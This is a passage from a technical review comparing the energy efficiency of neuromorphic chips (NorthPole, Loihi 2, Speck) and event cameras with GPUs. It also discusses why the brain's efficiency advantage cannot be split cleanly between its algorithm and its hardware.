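*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that ran IBM's Granite 3.3, a model with 8 billion weights. One copy of the model needed 84 cards in six servers, drew 10 kilowatts and generated about 9,550 tokens a second, including the time spent reading prompts. That is about 1 joule per token, or 1.4 joules per word.

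This is much less impressive than the earlier result. DeBole and colleagues don't compare the system with a GPU, but Chung and colleagues measured 0.151 joules per token on a busy GPU running a model with four times as many weights. Adding the rest of a data center's power would raise that to between 0.2 and 0.3 joules. The tasks and response times differ, so the comparison is rough, but NorthPole seems to use several times as much energy per token to run a smaller model. In return, it is fast, producing a new token for each user every 2.8 milliseconds.

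Part of the difference is that the 2024 figure counted only the cards. The six servers draw about 3.7 kilowatts even when idle, and their fans use more. The rest comes from how the model is spread across the cards. Each of its 40 layers takes two cards in sequence, and the last four cards share the output layer, which makes 81 stages. A user's next token can't start until the previous one has passed through every stage, so 28 users can keep at most 28 of the 81 stages busy while the system generates text. About two-thirds of the cards are waiting at any moment.

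More users would fill the waiting stages, but the on-chip memory must also hold the record of each conversation. It has room for 28 users with 2,048 tokens each. When DeBole and colleagues doubled the length to 4,096 tokens, they had to halve the number of users, and output fell by about half. If the power stayed the same, each token took about twice as much energy.

Larger models need even more cards. For a 120-billion-weight model from OpenAI, DeBole and colleagues plan on 440 cards in 28 servers. Its weights take up about 60 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which would fit in the main memory of a single H100. The model is a mixture of experts, so most of the cards would store experts that the current token doesn't use. The brain also keeps every weight in place and uses few at a time, but its inactive parts use little energy.

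### Continual learning on Loihi 2

Hajizada and colleagues used Loihi 2 to test a local learning rule together with the hardware designed for it. The learner had to recognize 40 kinds of object in videos from a robot-vision collection. It saw the frames one at a time, in order, and only once each. An ordinary network trained this way forgets earlier objects as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

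A pretrained image network on a separate GPU turned each frame into 1,280 numbers. The rest of the algorithm is a small spiking network, in which each neuron can store one prototype, a typical example of an object, in its weights:

1. Every prototype neuron multiplies the input by its weights and adds up the products. The total measures how similar the input is to its prototype.
2. The neuron with the most similar prototype spikes first and silences the others. Its label is the network's answer.
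3. If no prototype is similar enough, an unused neuron copies the input and becomes a new prototype.
4. Otherwise, a feedback signal moves the winner's weights toward the input if the answer was right and away from it if the answer was wrong.

The similarity measure works only if each set of weights w has a length of 1. An earlier version of the algorithm added αx to the weights, where x is the input and α the learning rate, and then rescaled them. Rescaling requires collecting all 1,280 weights to calculate their new length, which is √(1 + 2αy + α<sup>2</sup>), where y is the neuron's total from step 1. For a small α, this is close to 1 + αy. Dividing by 1 + αy has nearly the same effect as subtracting αyw, which each synapse can do by itself:

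Δw = αr(x − yw)

Here r is the feedback signal, which is +1 or −1 for the winner and 0 for every other neuron.

The working chip uses a simpler procedure than the full rule because of limits in its current software. It copies each prototype once, never adjusts it, and stores a new prototype after every wrong answer. The measured energy is therefore what the chip needs to memorize selected examples. The full rule has run only in simulation, where it needed about half as many prototypes. Hajizada and colleagues expect each update to take the same energy with either procedure, because the chip processes all the adjustable synapses anyway.

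They compared Loihi 2 with a Jetson Orin Nano, the same small NVIDIA board that Abreu and colleagues used. Their main baseline was Replay, a method that keeps 800 past samples and retrains on 50 of them alongside each new one. After one video of each kind of object, Loihi 2 was right 55.4% of the time and Replay 55.1%. After 25 videos, the scores were 90.0% and 91.6%.

| Compared with Loihi 2 | Times as long per sample | Times as much energy |
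|---|---|---|
| Replay on the Jetson's GPU | 7.3 | 341 |
| Same type of algorithm on the Jetson's GPU | 4.2 | 183 |
| Same type of algorithm on the Jetson's CPU | 1.6 | 70 |

The Jetson's central processor (CPU) used less than half as much energy as its GPU for this algorithm, because the task is too small for a GPU. Leaving out idle power shrinks the chip's advantage further, to about 88-fold over the GPU and 32-fold over the CPU. Number formats seem to matter less here, since switching Replay from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers barely changed its energy use on the GPU.

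Loihi 2 used less energy than the Jetson even though it performed more operations per sample, about 650,000 compared with 86,000. The Jetson performed fewer because it skipped prototypes that were still unused. Excluding idle power, each operation on Loihi 2 took about 20 picojoules, roughly 70 to 700 times as much energy as a synaptic operation in the brain.

These figures exclude the image network and the transfer of data between the chip and its host computer. The image network, EfficientNet-B0, does roughly 400 million MACs per frame, about 600 times as many operations as Loihi 2 does. A robot that ran this network on a GPU would save only a small part of its total energy by moving the last step to Loihi 2.

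### Which kinds of sparse learning saved time

Hajizada and colleagues then changed the network's settings one at a time to find out where the speed came from. The chip takes 20 time steps to process a sample, and it can run its learning engine after every step or only after the last. Running the engine only after the last step made processing a sample 5.6 times as fast. Sparse input helped less. When half the input numbers were zero, the time spent handling spikes fell by 28%.

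Updating only the winning neuron saved no time. The learning rule needs to change just 1,280 weights, but the engine reads all 384,000 adjustable synapses between the inputs and the prototypes. It also reads 90,300 synapses whose weights never change, because the software requires every connection into a neuron to be adjustable if any of them is. The engine can skip synapses based on the sending neuron's activity, but the winner is a receiving neuron, which the engine takes into account only after it has done most of the processing.

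If the engine could go straight to the winner's synapses, the chip would do about 73% fewer operations per sample. The learning rule is sparse enough to allow that saving, but this chip can't achieve it. In the brain, each synapse contains the machinery that changes it, so there is no list to read through.

### How the baseline changes the result

The reported advantage of Loihi 2 fell a lot between versions of the same paper, mostly because the conventional programs improved. In the May 2026 version, Hajizada and colleagues reported that Loihi 2 used 6,600 times less energy than the strongest method on the Jetson's GPU. They attributed a factor of 22.6 to the algorithm and 295 to the chip, which gives the algorithm 35% of the saving on a logarithmic scale. In the revised comparison with Replay, the algorithm accounts for a factor of 1.9 and the chip for 183, so the algorithm's share is 11%.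 Neither version tests the older methods on Loihi 2, so both calculations assume that the algorithm changes before the chip.

Programming can greatly affect efficiency, as one of the conventional methods shows. Streaming linear discriminant analysis, a statistical classifier, originally inverted a 1,280-by-1,280 matrix for every sample, which took about 2 billion MACs. Hajizada and colleagues replaced the inversion with an exact shortcut that takes 3.4 million. On the same GPU, the time per sample fell from 23.8 milliseconds to 2.15, and the energy above idle fell 23-fold. After 25 videos, the method's accuracy is 96.2%, which is higher than Loihi 2's.

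The baseline matters just as much on sensor tasks. In the experiment by Pierro and colleagues on removing noise from speech, the sound was divided into frames 8 milliseconds apart. The Loihi 2 model had 90% of its weights removed and used mostly 8-bit weights. The Jetson ran a smaller 32-bit model with all its weights, which cleaned the speech about equally well. The energy ratio depended on how the Jetson processed the frames and whether the time spent waiting for them counted:

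| How the Jetson processed the speech | Jetson energy / Loihi 2 energy |
|---|---|
| One frame at a time, without waiting | 1,200 |
| Ten frames at a time, without waiting | 149 |
| One frame at a time, at the speed of live speech | 32 |
| Ten frames at a time, at the speed of live speech | 3.3 |
| One whole recording | 8 |
| 256 whole recordings together | 0.03 |

The 32-fold ratio is the most relevant for a hearing aid or a phone call. The first two ratios include only the energy the chips use while computing, but a live device spends most of its time waiting for sound. The 3.3-fold ratio applies when the Jetson can wait for ten frames, which takes about 80 milliseconds, but the total delay should usually be no more than 40 milliseconds.

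When processing live speech in real time, Loihi 2 uses 1,128 microjoules per frame. At most 13 of those go into processing the frame, so about 99% of the energy goes to keeping the chip on. Its advantage over the Jetson in this setting comes mainly from its lower average power, about 0.14 watts compared with 4.6. The Jetson is built for much larger jobs, so a microcontroller designed for always-on devices would be a tougher baseline.

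### Why the gains are largest for small tasks

Starting a job on a GPU takes a fixed amount of time and energy, which hardly matters when the job is large. Among the methods that Hajizada and colleagues tested, Replay does 97 times as many multiply-accumulate operations per sample as the simplest learner, but takes only 1.5 times as long on the GPU. Most of the GPU's time on the simplest learner is therefore overhead. A neuromorphic processor avoids much of this overhead because its network is already in place when the input arrives.

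Small models also fit on one chip. The learning network filled about a third of a Loihi 2, and the noise-removal model also fit on one. When a model needs dozens of chips, the chips use energy to communicate and many are idle while others compute, as in the NorthPole rack and in Abreu and colleagues' language model on Loihi 2.

The third reason is that a device with a single user usually can't batch its inputs, while a data center with thousands of users can often keep its GPUs busy enough to make up for their separate memory.

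Intel has built a much larger Loihi 2 system, called Hala Point, with about as many neurons as an owl's brain. Intel reports early results of up to 15 trillion operations per joule on conventional deep networks without batching. Counting two operations per MAC, that is 7.5 trillion MACs per joule, about the peak rate of a data center full of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs at 4 bits, which need large batches to approach that rate. However, Intel's figure depends on networks with as few as a tenth of the usual connections and on units that are mostly inactive. If it counts the skipped connections as operations, the chips actually perform far fewer than 15 trillion operations per joule.

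Intel also suggests that future language models on such chips could save gigawatt-hours by learning continuously instead of being retrained periodically. So far, the language models in the NorthPole and Loihi 2 experiments have all been trained on GPUs. The brain's largest energy advantage over frontier models is in learning, which experiments on Loihi 2 have not tested directly. In the closest one, the chip stored examples of 40 kinds of object.

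## What have event-based sensors shown?

A neuromorphic processor can idle when no spikes arrive, but an ordinary camera keeps it busy by sending every pixel of every frame, even when nothing has changed. An event-based sensor sends only the changes, much as the eye does. This saves energy in the sensor, but in most devices the processor uses more energy than the sensor, so the total saving depends on what the processor does with the events.

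### How an event pixel works

Each pixel of an event camera works independently. It stores the logarithm of the brightness at the time of its last event and keeps comparing the current value with it. Gallego, Delbrück and colleagues (2019), in *Event-based Vision*, give the condition for a new event:

L(now) − L(last event) = ±C

Here L is the logarithm of the brightness and C is a threshold. When L differs from the stored value by C, the pixel sends its position, the time in microseconds and one bit for brighter or darker. It then stores the new value of L.

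Suppose the threshold corresponds to a 20% rise in brightness. If the brightness at a pixel rises from 100 to 250, the pixel sends five events, at 120, 144, 173, 207 and 249. A rise from 1 to 2.5 in a dark room also produces five, because logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences. The same object therefore produces about the same events in bright and dim light.

The design goes back to the silicon retina that Misha Mahowald and Carver Mead developed at Caltech between 1986 and 1992. Many of the cells that carry signals from the eye to the brain also respond mainly to change, some to brightening and others to darkening.

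Event cameras typically respond to brightness changes above a threshold set between 10% and 50%. With a much lower threshold, electrical noise triggers many false events. Event cameras also send almost no data about a still scene, so one mounted on a parked car can't detect another parked car in front of it.

### When an event camera sends more data

An ordinary black-and-white camera with 1,280 by 720 pixels, 8 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second sends 221 megabits a second, whatever it is looking at. An event needs more bits than a pixel in a frame, because it has to include its position and time. At 64 bits per event, an event camera of the same size would send:

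| Scene | Events per second | Megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves, and each pixel sends one false event every 10 seconds | 92,000 | 6 |
| A person walks past, and 5% of pixels send 20 events a second each | 920,000 | 59 |
| The camera turns, and 50% of pixels send 20 events a second each | 9.2 million | 590 |

The event camera sends more data than the frame camera above 3.5 million events a second, or 3.75 per pixel.

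Real scenes fall both above and below that threshold. Khacef, Weidel and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving fall detection at the edge using Sony IMX636 event-based vision sensor*, recorded people with a fixed camera. Walking produced an average of 1 million events a second, with peaks of 9 million. Freeman (2025), in *Scalable Event-Based Video Streaming for Machines with MoQ*, notes that an event camera of this size can easily produce more than 500 megabits a second when there is a lot of motion.

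These rates are for uncompressed data. Video compression also removes much of the repetition between frames, but only after the camera has read every pixel, and the compression uses energy.

### Detecting cars and pedestrians between frames

Event cameras look much better when compared with frame cameras that respond as quickly. In *Low-latency automotive vision with event cameras*, Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024) paired an event camera with an ordinary color camera that took 20 frames a second. The color camera leaves gaps of 50 milliseconds between frames, during which a car going 50 kilometers an hour travels 0.7 meters. The event camera filled those gaps, so the pair could detect a change within 0.2 milliseconds, as fast as a camera taking 5,000 frames a second.

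The pair sent 64.9 megabits per second, compared with 62.3 for a camera running at 45 frames per second. At the same number of bits per frame, a camera running at 5,000 frames per second would send about 6,900 megabits per second, over 100 times as much as the pair.

Gehrig and Scaramuzza's detector runs an ordinary image network on each frame. A second network then updates the result after every event, recalculating only the parts that the event affects. They scored how well the detector found and located cars and pedestrians on a scale from 0 to 100. By the end of a 50-millisecond gap between frames, its score hadn't fallen, while the score of a detector that used only the last frame had fallen by 10.8 points, or by 6.4 if it assumed that each object kept moving at a constant speed.

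Updating after one event takes about 0.03% as much computation as running a comparable detector that processes the events as a dense image. But the dense detector can process all the events in a gap at once, so it does less arithmetic in total if more than about 3,300 arrive. Subtracting the color camera's share of the data leaves about 37 megabits a second for the events, or roughly 29,000 events per gap at 64 bits each. Updating after each of them would take about nine times as much arithmetic as one dense pass. A version with fewer connections scores slightly lower but does 91% less work, which would bring its total to a little below one dense pass. The large saving applies only if the car needs an up-to-date answer after every event.

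Gehrig and Scaramuzza calculated energy by multiplying the number of multiply-accumulate operations by 1.69 picojoules, which leaves out the energy used to move data. On a laptop GPU, updating their network event by event instead of running it densely only reduced the running time from 30.8 milliseconds to 8.5. They expect larger gains to require different hardware.

### Events gathered into frames

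Most programs for event cameras count the events at each pixel over a short period, such as 40 milliseconds, and give the counts to an ordinary neural network as an image, rather than processing events one at a time. This loses the exact timing of the events. It also makes the amount of computation the same however many events occur, because an image of 100 by 100 pixels always has 10,000 counts, and a GPU normally multiplies the zeros along with the rest.

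Hajizada, Neumeier and colleagues (2026), in *CLANE*, measured the effect on energy. They extended the Loihi 2 object learner to human actions recorded with an event camera, and this time ran the image network on Loihi 2 as well. At 25 images a second, about 80% of the counts were zero. The networks had to learn 12 new actions from ten examples of each. For comparison, Hajizada and colleagues ran two conventional networks on the Jetson Orin Nano's GPU with the same learning method:

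| Processor and network | Accuracy | Time per clip (ms) | Energy per clip (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson, one image at a time | 73.0% | 80 | 427 |
| Jetson, whole clip together | 74.9% | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Loihi 2, spiking network | 70.4% | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Loihi 2 used 113 times less energy than the Jetson did when the Jetson processed images one by one, but almost twice as much as the Jetson did when the Jetson processed the whole clip together. The Jetson's GPU therefore achieved a similar saving without using the sparsity of the events.

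Processing the whole clip at once means waiting until the action is over. A device that had to respond during the action could repeatedly process the most recent part of the recording, but it would then analyze the same images many times. The measurements also used recorded events and left out the camera's energy use.

Even Loihi 2 used more energy when the same recordings were divided into shorter slices. Going from 25 to 500 images a second raised the energy for its image network from 1.5 to 25 millijoules, with no gain in accuracy. Shorter slices don't add events to a recording, although they can split one count into several spikes. The 17-fold increase suggests that much of the energy goes into running each time step, however few events it contains.

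### Energy used by a whole device

Event cameras use little power. *Helios 2.0* (2025) reports figures as low as 3 milliwatts, compared with 35 to 200 milliwatts for frame sensors. If the processor uses much more than that, a more efficient sensor makes little difference to total power use.

Bonazzi, Moosmann and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGlass*, measured a complete pair of smart glasses that recognizes hand gestures with an event camera. The glasses used 67.4 milliwatts while running continuously, or 5.2 millijoules per recognition, and classified 84% of gestures correctly for people who were not in the training data. An ordinary low-power processor receives the events as ten pairs of 64-by-64 images, or 81,920 numbers per recognition, however little the hand moves. Bonazzi and colleagues also cite similar glasses that detect objects with a color camera and use 62.9 milliwatts in total.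 The tasks differ, so this comparison doesn't show which sensor is better, but the event camera didn't make the whole device unusually efficient.

Khacef and colleagues built a fall detector from a Sony event camera and a Loihi 2, which can skip zeros. The camera's power rose only from 32 milliwatts at 0.1 million events a second to 73 at 300 million, so most of it was a fixed cost at ordinary event rates. The processor had a similar problem:

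| Network | Millions of synaptic operations per second | Fixed power (mW) | Power for operations (mW) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse spiking network | 26 | 46.0 | 0.3 | 58% |
| Larger, denser network | 1,059 | 80.7 | 8.2 | 84% |

The detection score, F1, is high only if the system catches most falls and raises few false alarms. The sparse network did 41 times fewer operations than the larger one but still used about half as much power.

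A dense version of the sparse network would need 55 times as many operations. At the 8 to 12 picojoules per operation that Khacef and colleagues measured, the extra operations would add 11 to 17 milliwatts. Skipping 98% of the operations therefore cut the processor's power by only 20 to 27%. The power test used stored recordings rather than the direct link between camera and chip, which worked electrically.

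Other devices also draw some power even when nothing moves. *EventEgo3D++* (2025) found no significant difference in a headset's power use between still scenes and fast motion, although its event camera had far more data to send during motion. *Sub-Millisecond Event-Based Eye Tracking on a Resource-Constrained Microcontroller* (2025) reports an average of 33 milliwatts for estimating gaze 120 times a second, excluding the camera. The microcontroller draws about 2 milliwatts between estimates, so running it only when the eye moved could save most of its energy.

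An always-on event camera can also save energy by waking the rest of a device only when something moves. *An Energy-Proportional Multimodal and Context-Aware Vision IoT Node* (2026) describes a monitor that works this way and runs for three months on a battery. Its processor is conventional, so a device can keep much of the saving without a neuromorphic chip. But the saving shrinks in busy scenes, where the processor has to stay on.

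### Sensor and processor on one chip

The Speck chip puts an event camera and a spiking processor on the same piece of silicon. *Spike-based dynamic computing with asynchronous sensing-computing neuromorphic chip* (Yao, Richter and colleagues, 2024) describes its 128-by-128-pixel camera and nine processing cores. When an event arrives, a core updates only the neurons whose filters cover that pixel. The chip has no clock, so its circuits don't switch when they have no events to process. At rest, the camera uses 0.15 milliwatts and the processor uses 0.42.

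An event on Speck takes only 15 bits because the processor handles it immediately, so it needs no timestamp. Yao and colleagues still estimate a typical rate of 50 to 100 megabits a second, assuming that 10 to 20% of pixels are active and firing as fast as they can. A frame camera with the same number of pixels would send only 4 megabits a second at 30 frames a second and 8 bits per pixel. Speck can handle the higher rate because the data never leaves the chip, and the sensor sends almost nothing when nothing moves.

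Yao and colleagues also improved the algorithm. They found that ordinary spiking networks fire about equally often at every time step, whether or not the input is informative. They added a small attention module that picks out the less useful half of the input and discards it. They then ran both versions on Speck and on an RTX 3090, a large desktop GPU, which provides all four measurements for a swap test:

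| Task | GPU, all input (mW) | GPU, half the input (mW) | Speck, all input (mW) | Speck, half the input (mW) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gestures | 30,078 | 30,079 | 9.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Walking style by day | 30,047 | 30,048 | 16.1 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| Walking style at night | 30,049 | 30,049 | 46.8 | 12.3 | 3.8 |

Discarding half the input cut Speck's power use by 55 to 74% but didn't reduce the GPU's. The new algorithm's entire saving therefore came from its interaction with the hardware. Accuracy on Speck rose by 4 to 9 points, so the saving didn't come from worse performance.

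The comparison between the chips is much less informative. On gestures, the GPU used about 7,900 times as much power as Speck, but 30 of its 30.1 watts were idle power, and a desktop GPU would be impractical in a gesture sensor. Excluding idle power, Speck's advantage with half the input falls to between 4-fold and 23-fold. Those ratios are uncertain because running the network raised the GPU's power by less than 0.3%, which is hard to measure accurately. The tests also used recorded events and left out Speck's camera. In a more practical comparison, Science News' *A new ‘eye’ may radically change how robots see* reports that a robot using Speck to work out its location needed 10% as much energy as conventional systems.

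Event cameras make it possible to separate the energy saved by not sending unchanged data from other savings. A device gets the full benefit only if its sensor, code and processor all work with changes instead of whole images. Software can produce a similar code by subtracting each frame from the next, but only after an ordinary camera has read and sent every pixel. Connecting an event camera to a GPU avoids that waste, but the GPU still does the full computation on every image it builds from the events. Speck avoids both inefficiencies, and its resting power is low enough that the savings noticeably reduce its total power use.

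## Why can the brain's advantage not be divided cleanly?

Yao and colleagues could run a full swap test because Speck and a desktop GPU could each run the same two networks, which let them measure all four combinations. The same test on the brain would mean running the brain's algorithm on a GPU and a transformer in living neurons, and nobody can do either. Even if somebody could, researchers would still disagree about what counts as one operation, and about whether features such as sparse activity belong to the algorithm or the hardware. The brain's algorithm also evolved to suit neurons, and engineers chose transformers to suit GPUs, so each would be at a disadvantage on the other's hardware. These problems rule out a single percentage for the brain, but not narrower answers about particular tasks and machines.

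### The swaps nobody can run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on somebody's diary can imitate the writer's style, but it will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. A swap test needs an emulation, because a simulation may reach the same output by a different algorithm.

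Neuroscientists don't yet know which biological details a brain emulation has to include. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the candidates include direct electrical links between cells, particular proteins and the glial cells that surround neurons. Most models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole circuits behave. A complete wiring diagram wouldn't answer the question, because nobody can reliably work out what a circuit does from its structure. Programmers have run networks approaching the size of the human brain on large GPU clusters, but with greatly simplified neurons.

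Senk, Kurth and colleagues review a decade of attempts to simulate the about 100,000 neurons beneath one square millimeter of cortex in *Constructive community race* (2025). In the most efficient GPU run, an RTX 4090 used 0.074 microjoules per synaptic event, or 71 joules for each simulated second. They cite estimates of 19 to 760 femtojoules per event for real synapses. At those rates, the tissue would use less than a millijoule per second, so the GPU uses roughly 100,000 to 4 million times as much energy.

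The brain's hardware doesn't account for that whole factor. The program updates each neuron at least 10,000 times per simulated second, or about 4,000 times per spike, whereas a real membrane changes its voltage without any calculation. The GPU uses about 350 times as much energy per synaptic event as an A100 running a language model for one user uses per multiply-accumulate operation (MAC). A program that performed the circuit's function differently might use far less energy, but nobody knows exactly what that function is.

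The benchmark avoids this question by accepting any program whose spikes have the right statistics. Senk and colleagues note that a program can replace the individual weights in each population of neurons with a single value and still match those statistics. In a real brain, the individual weights store much of what the animal has learned, so a program could discard all of that information and still pass the benchmark.

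Running a transformer in neurons is even further off, since nobody can set trillions of synapses to chosen strengths. A person could do a transformer's arithmetic with pencil and paper. At ten seconds per calculation, the 10<sup>14</sup> calculations in one chatbot reply would take about 30 million years, and the person's brain would use 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. But that figure only reflects how inefficient people are at arithmetic by hand, and neurons wired as a transformer might be much more efficient.

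One of the two missing measurements may eventually become possible, at least for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish, where researchers could test which details matter. There is no comparable plan for the transformer.

### The unit of comparison

Synaptic events are easy to count in a simulation, but the count doesn't measure how much computation each event involves. Most artificial networks treat a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Al Mubasher and Awad note that many cortical neurons also process inputs along their branches, which respond nonlinearly by themselves. One synaptic event may therefore be equivalent to several multiply-accumulate operations (MACs).

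The choice of unit doesn't change the 11,000-fold gap in training energy, but it does change how that gap divides:

| MACs credited to each synaptic event | Hardware's factor | Hardware's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 to 130 | 27 to 52% |
| 10 | 130 to 1,300 | 52 to 77% |
| 100 | 1,300 to 13,000 | 77 to 102% |

The last row is plausible, since *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* credits the brain with 14 to 140 operations per event. Hardware could therefore account for anything from a quarter of the gap to all of it, and measuring joules would not narrow the range. Comparing the energy used for a whole task avoids the problem but gives only the total gap.

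### Features that fit under both labels

Sparse activity accounts for a factor of about 140 in Cannell's 15,000-fold difference in power. If it counts as part of the algorithm, the algorithm's share is 51% on a logarithmic scale. But sparse activity could also count as part of the substrate, because the brain's energy supply can't support more spikes. The same measurements would then give the algorithm a share of zero.

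Noise is just as hard to classify. Synapses often fail to release any transmitter when a spike arrives. This may be a hardware fault that the brain tolerates because reliable synapses would use more energy, or the brain's algorithm may need the random variation it creates. Ikemoto's noisy network needs such variation, and a digital chip running it has to use extra energy to generate random numbers that an unreliable synapse would supply without that extra energy.

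Storing weights at the synapse restricts the brain's algorithm, even though it looks like purely a hardware feature and NorthPole copies it in silicon. A convolutional network reuses each filter across the image, so what the filter learns in one place applies everywhere. A brain has separate synapses for each position and can't share their strengths that way. The brain saves the energy of fetching weights but has to build, and perhaps train, many more synapses.

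*Is the mind a program?*, an online essay, argues that evolution should produce this kind of mixing, because keeping software separate from hardware takes energy and natural selection builds new mechanisms out of whatever already exists. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarizes a related point from the philosopher Rosa Cao, that a neuron's response depends on its chemical surroundings and its history, and that the processes that keep it alive run together with the ones that carry signals.

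Whether a feature of the brain counts as algorithm or hardware matters less to an engineer, who can copy it in software on an existing chip and measure the saving. Any further saving that appears only on a new chip comes from the interaction between algorithm and hardware, like Speck's saving from discarding half its input.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Deep neural networks are the main example. By Hooker's account, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, but deep networks didn't gain wide acceptance until decades later. The CPUs of the time had to move all their data through one narrow channel, which made large matrix multiplications slow. GPUs, developed for graphics,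 were much better at them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Successful algorithms also influence the design of the next chips. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, so companies design for networks they expect to stay popular. Less common networks then fall further behind. For example, capsule networks, an unusual kind of image network, run reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and other chips built for matrix arithmetic.

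Al Mubasher and Awad explain in their 2026 survey why backpropagation fits these chips so well:

- Most of its work is dense matrix multiplication, which the chips do best.
- It processes a batch in lockstep, which keeps thousands of arithmetic units synchronized.
- The chips' fast memory makes it practical to store activations for the backward pass.
- Large batches spread the fixed overhead over many examples.

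Neuromorphic processors handle sparse events well, but no learning rule that suits them can compete with backpropagation in large, deep networks. Engineers therefore usually train large spiking networks on GPUs and then move them to neuromorphic processors.

A swap test between backpropagation and a local rule on a GPU therefore partly measures which one the GPU was designed for. A fairer test would give each rule its own chip and years of tuning, which nobody has done. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

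The hardware lottery can't explain everything, since a better chip wouldn't fix forward-forward's low accuracy. But researchers have spent far more time improving backpropagation, partly because it runs well on their machines, so some of the difference in accuracy may be an indirect result of the hardware.

### Mortal computation

Hinton's 2022 paper on the forward-forward algorithm describes an extreme case of fitting an algorithm to its hardware. Ordinary AI weights are "immortal" because any suitable chip can run them. Analog chips vary slightly, and a learning rule could adapt the weights to one chip's peculiarities, but those weights would work only on that chip. Hinton called this mortal computation because "it dies with the hardware" (quoted in Kleiner, 2024, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*). In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton explains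 that the advantage is that the hardware can use very little power and doesn't need precise manufacturing.

Mortal computation gives up the ability to copy weights, so a new device has to learn by imitating the old one's outputs, as a student learns from a teacher. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy 10<sup>15</sup> bits, Cannell's estimate of what the brain holds, in 28 hours. A word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, so a teacher talking at 200 words a minute would need more than half a million years to convey as much. A student doesn't need every bit, but teaching is still very slow.

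Analog devices also can't average their weights to pool what they have learned, because the same weight has a different effect in each device. Thousands of identical digital models can each learn from different data and average their weight changes, so every copy benefits from all the data. Hinton considers this the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

These losses affect energy as well as convenience. Suppose N copies of a system are in use. The energy per copy is:

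- Digital: T/N + d
- Mortal: t + m

Here T is the energy used to train the digital model once, and t is the energy used to train each mortal device. In operation, each copy of the digital model uses energy d, and each mortal device uses m. If T is 50,000 megawatt-hours and t is 4.4 megawatt-hours, the energy a brain uses in 25 years, then the digital model uses less training energy per copy once there are more than about 11,000 copies. Beyond that number, the mortal device uses less energy overall only if it saves more in operation than the extra energy used to train it.

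An engineer can't run a swap test on mortal weights but can run one on the learning rule. The engineer could use the same rule to train a digital chip and several analog ones from scratch, then compare the energy they needed to reach equal accuracy. The interaction between rule and hardware would probably be large, because a rule that exploits a device's peculiarities gains nothing on a chip without them.

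Kleiner, who studies consciousness, points out that Hinton's idea of mortal computation has two readings. A mortal computation could be an ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer doesn't know, or it could depend on physical properties that no ordinary program has. On the first reading, someone who measured a device thoroughly enough could copy what it had learned, so the algorithm could in principle be separated from the hardware. This reading seems to fit analog chips, since engineers routinely simulate circuits before building them.

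### Whether brain-like efficiency requires living cells

Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, makes a stronger claim, that only living tissue can feasibly do what the brain does. The argument rests on a definition. A system is "practically medium independent" if some formal description of it meets two conditions:

1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material.
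2. The description accounts for everything that researchers have observed the system to do.

Today's artificial networks meet the first condition but not the second, because they leave out the brain's chemistry. Simulating every relevant molecule might meet the second condition but would use far too many resources to meet the first.

Chirimuuta expects no description of the brain to meet both, and illustrates why with an arm used to send signals. If the arm can only be up or down, it conveys one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, it conveys four. The second code carries more information, but it depends on how the arm moves and is harder to transfer to, say, a candle. Brains evolved under tight energy limits, so they should have come to use many physical properties of their cells, including local chemical reactions that use much less energy than spikes. A digital chip makes no use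 of most of its physical properties, and even uses energy to keep them from interfering, for example by running fans. Chirimuuta concludes that human-like general intelligence isn't feasible on digital hardware.

Some philosophers reply that computation is medium independent by definition. Chirimuuta reports Zoe Drayson's argument that the properties of neural tissue affect how the brain computes, but any computation is a formal procedure that other materials could also carry out. This may be correct, but it concerns what is possible in principle, not how much energy another material would need.

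A more relevant reply is that much of the chemistry may not matter to cognition. Chirimuuta mentions a 2018 study by Arkhipov and colleagues in which a very simplified model of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. If a few variables can summarize most of the chemistry, a single description could meet both conditions.

The main weakness of the argument is that a machine doesn't have to copy the brain's solution. Copying it does seem inefficient. BrainScaleS, a system that gives every neuron its own analog circuit, uses about 12 nanojoules per synaptic event on a reduced version of the cortical model, at least 16,000 times the estimates for real synapses. But Senk and colleagues note that silicon components are much smaller than the brain's and switch much faster, so many signals can take turns on one wire. Language models take advantage of this speed, and a mid-sized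 one on a busy GPU uses less energy per word than a whole brain does.

Chirimuuta allows for such systems, accepting that artificial networks may have an "alien" form of intelligence. In this argument, human-like AI means a system that achieves human abilities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's algorithms. The claim is plausible for that kind of copy, though Chirimuuta doesn't estimate how much energy it would need and calls for others to do so. It doesn't follow that a machine must use more energy than a brain to do the same tasks in another way.

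Milinkovic and Aru are more moderate. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they hold that processes in the brain, from ion channels to brain-wide rhythms, are so tightly coupled that changing one level alters the whole computation. But they think other materials could have the same organization. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they haven't shown these features to be essential to consciousness, since the features might only be part of how biology happens to produce it. The same objection applies to energy, because these features don't necessarily cause the brain's efficiency.

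### What partial comparisons can answer

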